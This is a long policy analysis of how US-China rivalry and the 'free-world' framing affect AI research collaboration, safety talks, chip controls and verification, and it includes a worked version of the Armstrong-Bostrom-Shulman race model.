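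Jin and colleagues found that researchers gave more attention to saving compute after 2022, which is the best statistical evidence of a change in Chinese research topics. The chip controls are a plausible cause, but the framing isn't necessarily one. Nobody seems to have measured the framing's effect on Western safety research. Counting how often Western safety papers cite comparable Chinese ones, before and after 2022, would be a good start.

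### Anthropic's access rule and Yao Shunyu

In September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations from using Claude if they are majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by owners from China or other places where it does not sell Claude. The company reasoned that Beijing could force Chinese-owned organisations to share data or help its intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve competing models. A researcher at a Chinese company's Singapore office therefore can't openly test Claude for safety problems or use it to write code.

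There is good documentation of the rule but little of its effect on research. Researchers can turn to other models, and those in mainland China already had no official access. Anthropic could partly answer the question by publishing how many research accounts it has closed and whether it makes exceptions for safety testing. Such exceptions would support its own aim of letting outsiders in every country check what frontier models do.

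Yao Shunyu resigned from Anthropic about two weeks after the rule. A physicist, he had joined in October 2024 and worked on what became Claude 3.7 Sonnet (another AI researcher of the same name moved from OpenAI to Tencent). In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He says the other 60% was more complicated and mostly involved internal information he couldn't disclose.

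People who cite his resignation often leave out his next remark, that he believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with such a statement. He also still recommended the company as one of the best places for physicists to start in AI, and said he wanted to know more than one laboratory.

A 40% weight on the statements does not establish whether he would have left without them, since the undisclosed reasons may have been enough by themselves. His remark that he saw no way to stay suggests that the statements mattered a great deal to him. He joined Google DeepMind ten days after resigning from Anthropic, so the American AI industry did not lose a researcher.

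His account covers one case and gives only his impression of his colleagues. Employment records would be better evidence. If Anthropic's language drives away Chinese researchers, they should quit the company or turn down its offers more often than they do at Google or OpenAI, and the difference should grow after September 2025.

### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 far more researchers became involved in a dispute over the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important in machine learning. Its new handbook appeared to bar papers from organisations on an American sanctions list. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned from their roles and that the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed.

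The reaction soon spread beyond computer science. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reports that the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott. The article names Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the organisations affected. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes the association accusing the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

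NeurIPS (2026) then apologised, explaining that its handbook had linked to a government search tool covering many more restrictions than the conference had to follow. It blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, corrected the link, and said that its policy matched those of other scientific societies, including the IEEE. The IEEE had made a similar mistake in 2019, when it barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers and lifted the ban within days.

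Some of the critics were Western. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* quotes Anthony Zador, an American neuroscientist, who said the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive". Before the correction, others had suggested moving the foundation out of American jurisdiction. The corrected handbook still notes that the foundation must comply with American sanctions.

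The resignations, the boycott and the apology are documented, but they are weak evidence about the free-world framing. No one at NeurIPS argued that democracies should keep Chinese research out. The rule came from a cautious reading of sanctions law, a mistake that even a well-advised conference can make because American restrictions on Chinese companies have become so numerous. The organisers reversed it because researchers objected. The rule would not have existed without the rivalry between the governments, but the organisers themselves seem to have favoured including Chinese research.

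The lasting effect is also unclear. The organising committee for NeurIPS 2026, which opens on 6 December, still includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from Ant Group, a Chinese company. Researchers can compare the conference's share of papers from Chinese institutions with its share in earlier years and with the share at rival conferences that had no such dispute. A fall at NeurIPS alone would suggest that the boycott reduced Chinese participation even after the apology.

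### Travel and joint papers

Beijing restricts contact as well. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. The fear of detention is a response to American conduct, including the 2018 arrest of a Huawei executive in Canada at Washington's request. Officials would worry about leaked secrets in any contest over a valuable technology. Outsiders haven't seen the instructions and can't tell how many researchers stayed at home because of them.

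Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together in 2021 than researchers from any other pair of countries, and about four times as many as they had in 2010. But the number rose by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest annual growth since 2010.

That slowdown came before the chip controls of 2022, ChatGPT and Amodei's essays, so none of them can have caused it. The pandemic had stopped most travel. The US Justice Department was also running its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that led to charges against several academics with ties to China and made others wary of such ties. Political hostility may well have reduced cooperation, but it was an older kind that had little to do with who should build powerful AI.

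A proper test would follow individual scientists who had written papers with Chinese colleagues before 2022, and compare how many kept doing so in AI and in a less sensitive field such as astronomy. A fall confined to AI would point to the technology contest. If that fall were steepest in AI safety, critics of the framing would have their best evidence yet, because both governments say they want to share that work.

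### Whether safety funders paid for hawkish policy

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Georgetown University $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The foundation was the largest funder of research on AI risk, and critics say it used CSET to push Washington towards confrontation with China.

They can point to people and papers that clearly link CSET to the Biden administration's chip controls. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who later advised the Biden White House on technology and national security. In February 2020 CSET published Carrick Flynn's recommendations for controls on chipmaking equipment. His colleague Saif Khan told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would help "ensure that democracies lead in advanced chips", and joined the National Security Council the following month. Eighteen months later the administration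 imposed controls much like those Flynn and Khan had proposed.

The reply is that CSET spent much of its early effort showing that China was weaker than Washington believed. In December 2019 its researchers Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars a year on AI research, while American officials were quoting tens of billions. In 2023 Helen Toner of CSET, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in a Foreign Affairs article, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, that the United States could regulate AI at home without losing its lead. Some people who followed this work closely say that its aim was to calm fears that could feed an arms race.

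Both accounts can be true, because the same research can reduce the fear of China and strengthen the case for controls. If China makes few advanced chips and depends on foreign equipment, it is a weaker competitor, and cutting off the equipment will hurt it more. Khan made both points in his testimony. He also urged Washington to look for ways to work with China to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. CSET therefore opposed exaggeration while some of its best-known researchers supported a policy that Beijing regards as hostile.

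The money helped these researchers reach people in power, but Washington might have acted the same way without it. An AI commission set up by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Matheny sat on that commission, so its advice was not wholly independent of CSET, but Schmidt and Congress had their own reasons for worrying about China.

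Claims about what the funders privately wanted are mostly rumour. One effective altruist repeated reports that leading figures around the foundation agreed with Aschenbrenner about China, but gave them about a 50% chance of being true. Others in the movement remember a strong consensus against arms races. Some think Washington influenced the researchers more than they influenced it. In their view, anyone who said that AI would be enormously powerful and that beating China was not urgent struggled to get a hearing, so people adopted tougher views or left. If so, the framing has changed research, but the evidence so far is personal impressions.

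Researchers could test these explanations against each other using public records, since Coefficient Giving publishes its grants and the think tanks publish their papers. Raters who did not know who had funded each paper could score how threatening it made China look and whether it favoured controls. Researchers could then compare each author's scores before and after their first grant. If the grants changed authors' views, their papers should become more hawkish soon after the money arrived, wherever they lived. If moving to Washington changed their views, the shift should follow the move, with or without a grant.

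## Whether the framing makes cooperation harder

Even if the free-world framing has changed few laws or research projects, it could still make the United States and China less willing to cooperate on safety, or less careful if they don't cooperate. Supporters of chip controls expect a long American lead to have the opposite effect. A simple mathematical model supports part of each argument, and the two governments' dealings since 2023 give some idea of how much hostility has hindered cooperation.

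### Lead and enmity in a two-team race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

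In this model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Enmity here measures only how a team values a rival's success, so it can be high even between people who are polite to each other.

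Suppose that two teams know each other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of success.
3. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*.
4. The follower stays behind if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

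The leader wants to be as safe as it can be and still win. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, the lead divided by the enmity, or total safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.05 to overtake, which makes overtaking worth 0.05. Staying behind is worth the same (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05), so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, overtaking would be worth 0.3 to the follower and staying behind only 0.1.

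In the model, doubling the lead helps as much as halving the enmity. The result therefore equally supports Anthropic's claim that a longer lead lets the leader be more careful and the critics' claim that hostility makes the leader less careful.

A policy can increase both the lead and the enmity, and its effect on safety then depends on the ratio of lead to enmity. Suppose chip controls double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but anger Beijing enough to double the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. Safety stays at 0.5. If the enmity started at 0.8, it could rise only to 1, the highest value in the paper, so doubling the lead would still raise safety from 0.25 to 0.4. Provoking a rival therefore does the most harm to safety while relations are still fairly good.

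Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity matters in the steps above. If the United States leads, its safety depends on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. Insults may affect that view a little, but Americans' stated plans for using a lead probably affect it much more. An official in Beijing who reads that democracies should gain military superiority and then set the terms has good reason to fear losing. Amodei and Aschenbrenner also propose sharing the benefits of AI with countries that accept limits, which would lower enmity if Beijing believed the offer.

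The lead in the formula is the gap between the top two teams, whatever their nationality. The paper does not give each follower its own enmity, but doing so shows when China would matter even if an American company were closer. The leader then has to stop every follower from overtaking, so its safety is the lowest value of Δ/*e* among them. An American rival 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2 would allow a safety level of 0.5. A Chinese rival 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9 would allow only 0.33, so the Chinese company would determine how far the leader cut corners. If chip controls pushed the Chinese company back to 0.6 behind, safety would rise only to 0.5, because the American rival would then set the limit.

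### When the teams cannot see each other

Companies keep their best models secret, so the assumption that everyone knows the lead is doubtful. If each of two teams knows only its own capability *x*, the formula becomes *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), which no longer includes the lead. A team with a capability of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.8 then chooses a safety level of 0.33. Halving the enmity raises that to 0.43, a 29% increase, whereas with a known lead it would have doubled the safety level.

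In this version, a team becomes safer when it is stronger itself, and secretly weakening its rival would not change the team's behaviour. But chip controls are public, and both sides know roughly whom the controls weaken. The paper doesn't cover that case, because it draws both teams' capabilities from the same range.

The range matters too. Armstrong and colleagues call its upper end *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

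| | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 0.6, enmity 0.8** | 63% | 78% | 75% |
| **μ = 0.6, enmity 0.4** | 25% | 71% | 52% |
| **μ = 2, enmity 0.8** | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| **μ = 2, enmity 0.4** | 0% | 16% | 19% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer or leaves it equally safe in every column. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are always the safest, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. But when corner-cutting can easily decide the race, knowing both teams' capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, and far safer if enmity is low. For governments, comparing methods for testing models therefore seems fairly safe, but comparing results could reveal that the two countries are close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy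 also makes it harder to build trust.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that the race happens once, that no team can copy the winner, and that everyone agrees on how dangerous the AI is. An official who thought the danger was a hoax would see no reason to slow down. The model also assumes the teams can't make a deal, so it shows how hostility affects their caution without an agreement but reveals little about whether they could reach one.

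### Summits and safety institutes

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Former prime minister Liz Truss urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation, but he replied that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. China sent a vice-minister and joined the United States, the EU and 26 other countries in signing the summit's declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

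China was not among the smaller group of governments, all of them American partners, that backed a plan on the second day to test new models before release. In 2024 the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes with nine other founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. These institutes compare testing methods, which Chinese and American evaluators would also have to do together before either country could trust the other's results.

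The free-world framing may explain the choice to leave China out, since Washington preferred to start with countries it trusted. Kenya's membership shows that a country didn't have to be close to the frontier to join. There was also a practical obstacle, because China had no official safety institute in 2024. The Chinese association that now presents itself as a counterpart appeared only in February 2025, and by then China's exclusion had become routine and nobody needed to defend it.

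Washington has also stayed out of agreements that China joined. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the joint statement on inclusive AI, while the United States and Britain refused. In 2024, the United States and China had each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the UN General Assembly. The Trump administration's dislike of international rules could explain the American refusal in Paris at least as well as hostility to China does. Trump objected to such rules again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

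### Talks between the two governments

The first official American-Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on chips. This is the best direct evidence that the controls made safety talks harder. It concerns the policy more than the language, since Chinese diplomats would have wanted the chips however Washington had worded its refusal.

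Two years later, chip controls had become less of an obstacle. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that they were absent from the May 2026 summit in Beijing, partly because China felt less urgency about getting relief from them as it built up its own industry. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also said that the two sides had not discussed them, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. China, which had complained most about American framing, was the first to announce an AI dialogue after the summit, and for some time Washington issued no matching statement.

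In an account of that summit, Fudan University's AI governance centre saw the meeting's value in a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and in continued dialogue. In June, researchers at the same centre accused Anthropic of using a proposed pause to serve its own interests. Chinese scholars can evidently distrust an American company and still welcome talks with the US government.

Hostile language did not stop the two governments from talking in September. The American advisory on distillation, Bessent's remark that the Chinese would not pause and Amodei's essay all came in the first half of the month. Later that month the governments held their first dialogue on AI, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within days Trump and Xi had agreed to a continuing dialogue and to the incident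 channel. Berkowitz reported that Bessent himself had pushed for the channel in the meetings before the summit.

So harsh words, some of them from the negotiator himself, did not prevent an agreement, though they may have made it less specific. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). But a new channel between two bureaucracies might well be vague even if they were on excellent terms.

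The two governments also described the agreement differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council promising it "in November 2026". The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI.

By China's account, the dialogue met once in September, though that depends on what counts as a meeting. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the leaders' meeting on 19 November, mentions coordination on AI safety but no session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Abiri still described the next round as set for that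 month in the Chinese magazine Caixin. There is no clear public evidence that a separate session took place in November.

Abiri thinks the channel is a good first step, but it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to talk next about what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would be much harder to discuss, because the US might have to accept the rules that opponents of regulation say would make it lose the race.

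Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But according to the Chinese account, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning the military. Neither side has explained how the promise will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). It may rule out very little, because an officer who approves a list of targets in seconds is "involved" in the decision.

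That same week the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict, saying the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". Xi went ahead with the meeting anyway. He had welcomed Trump at the airport, which *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) says he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power.

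Relying on the current warmth between the US and China has risks. The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it ends badly, officials may stop talking about AI for reasons unrelated to AI. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Scientists, AI workers and the problem of checking

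Unofficial talks have produced more specific commitments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists to agree on dangers and remedies. Participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who works at Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they called for ways to verify that developers respect such limits.

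These meetings show that the framing has not stopped scientists in the two countries from describing the danger in the same terms. They show less about governments, because scientists give up nothing by signing a statement. A government that accepted the same red line would have to stop its own companies from automating AI research, work that American companies are already doing.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The signatories said that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them,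 but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

The July request that Nolan quotes names no adversary and does not depend on who is ahead. Amodei's September essay used the same word but added chip restrictions and the danger of a Chinese lead. Amodei did not contradict himself by signing the request and writing the essay, but the request is easier for a Chinese researcher to support. It also leaves open whether a slowdown should preserve the American lead, the question on which the two governments differ most.

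The letter's signatories wanted government help partly because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to a less careful one. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted someone neutral to verify that every company was following the same rules. Verification is harder between countries. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that measurements of what models can do are often wrong.

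Data centres are easier to count than models, but satellites give inspectors limited information. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of the Huawei campus at Horinger at between 36,000 and 141,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A treaty could, for example, limit any training run to what 80,000 H100s can do in 100 days, or eight million chip-days. Horinger would reach that limit in 222 days at the low estimate and 57 days at the high one. Satellites would show that the site was large enough to matter, but not whether its owner was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

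Inspectors would therefore need to enter the buildings or use chips that keep a reliable record of their work. American export policy could both help and hinder this verification. Chips that report their location would help catch smugglers and check compliance with a treaty. But restrictions encourage Chinese companies to hide the Nvidia chips they obtain illegally and to buy from Huawei, and Washington can't require Huawei's chips to report anything. A Chinese company could hardly declare smuggled chips to an inspector without admitting how it got them, so an honest count might first require some kind of amnesty.

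### Competing organisations

In July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan, which offered American technology to countries that joined America's "AI alliance". Three days later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China has since promoted it as a body open to everyone, especially poorer countries that want help building their own AI. China also used the Shanghai conference of July 2026 to form AI partnerships with 28 countries, most in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

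The United States has reportedly warned partners against joining rival initiatives. If so, it is treating membership as a question of loyalty, which is what Chinese officials mean when they complain of exclusive groups. An American official could answer that a Chinese-led organisation would hardly be neutral, and that governments which adopt its standards may become tied to Chinese suppliers. Both objections seem fair, and a country can have good reason to distrust both superpowers' groups.

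Rival blocs need not prevent a deal between the countries that lead them. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while each led a military alliance. The split does more harm to other countries. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta that wants to know whether a model is safe would benefit from one set of tests that both superpowers accept, but it may instead get two sets from bodies that do not recognise each other's results. News of an AI accident in such a country would also reach the new incident channel only if Washington or Beijing chose to pass it on.

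### Whether a lead creates leverage

Lizzi Lee asked what cooperation on frontier safety could mean while Washington restricts China's access to frontier compute. The partial answer that emerged in autumn 2026 was warnings about accidents, a pledge on military decisions and perhaps an exchange of testing methods. None of these slows either country down or changes who is ahead. An agreement on pacing would slow them down and might also change who is ahead, but the two governments have not begun to negotiate one. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the September summit left unresolved.

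Supporters of the restrictions, including Anthropic, reply that Beijing negotiates because the United States has an advantage. Bessent explained China's interest in talks this way in May. But according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the same talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Each side attributes the other's willingness to talk to its own strength, and the talks alone can't show which is right.

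Leverage also requires something that Beijing wants and Washington would give up. Chips are the obvious candidate, but the Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments, as it did in 2024. If Washington followed this advice, it would still gain time from the controls but could not bargain with them. Chinese demand for the chips on offer is also doubtful. Lee described earlier openings for H200 sales as "effectively dead on arrival" in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and Bessent was still reporting a "paucity of orders" in November. Newer chips might appeal to Beijing more, but Bessent said the H200 remained the best that China could buy.

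Supporters of a lead can defend chip controls without the leverage argument. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lead makes the leader safer even without an agreement, because overtaking becomes less worthwhile. This argument for the controls is coherent, but it is about managing without cooperation. It also assumes that the leader uses the lead to improve safety, which companies may not do if an American competitor is equally close.

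If Washington won't trade chips, it could offer things that would barely reduce its lead, such as early warning of dangerous model behaviour, help with defences against AI-designed diseases, or a guaranteed share of medical and economic benefits. In the model, such an offer lowers the follower's enmity and leaves the lead intact. But Beijing would have to believe the offer, and it has seen one American president ban a chip and the next allow its sale, then tighten the rules again within a year.
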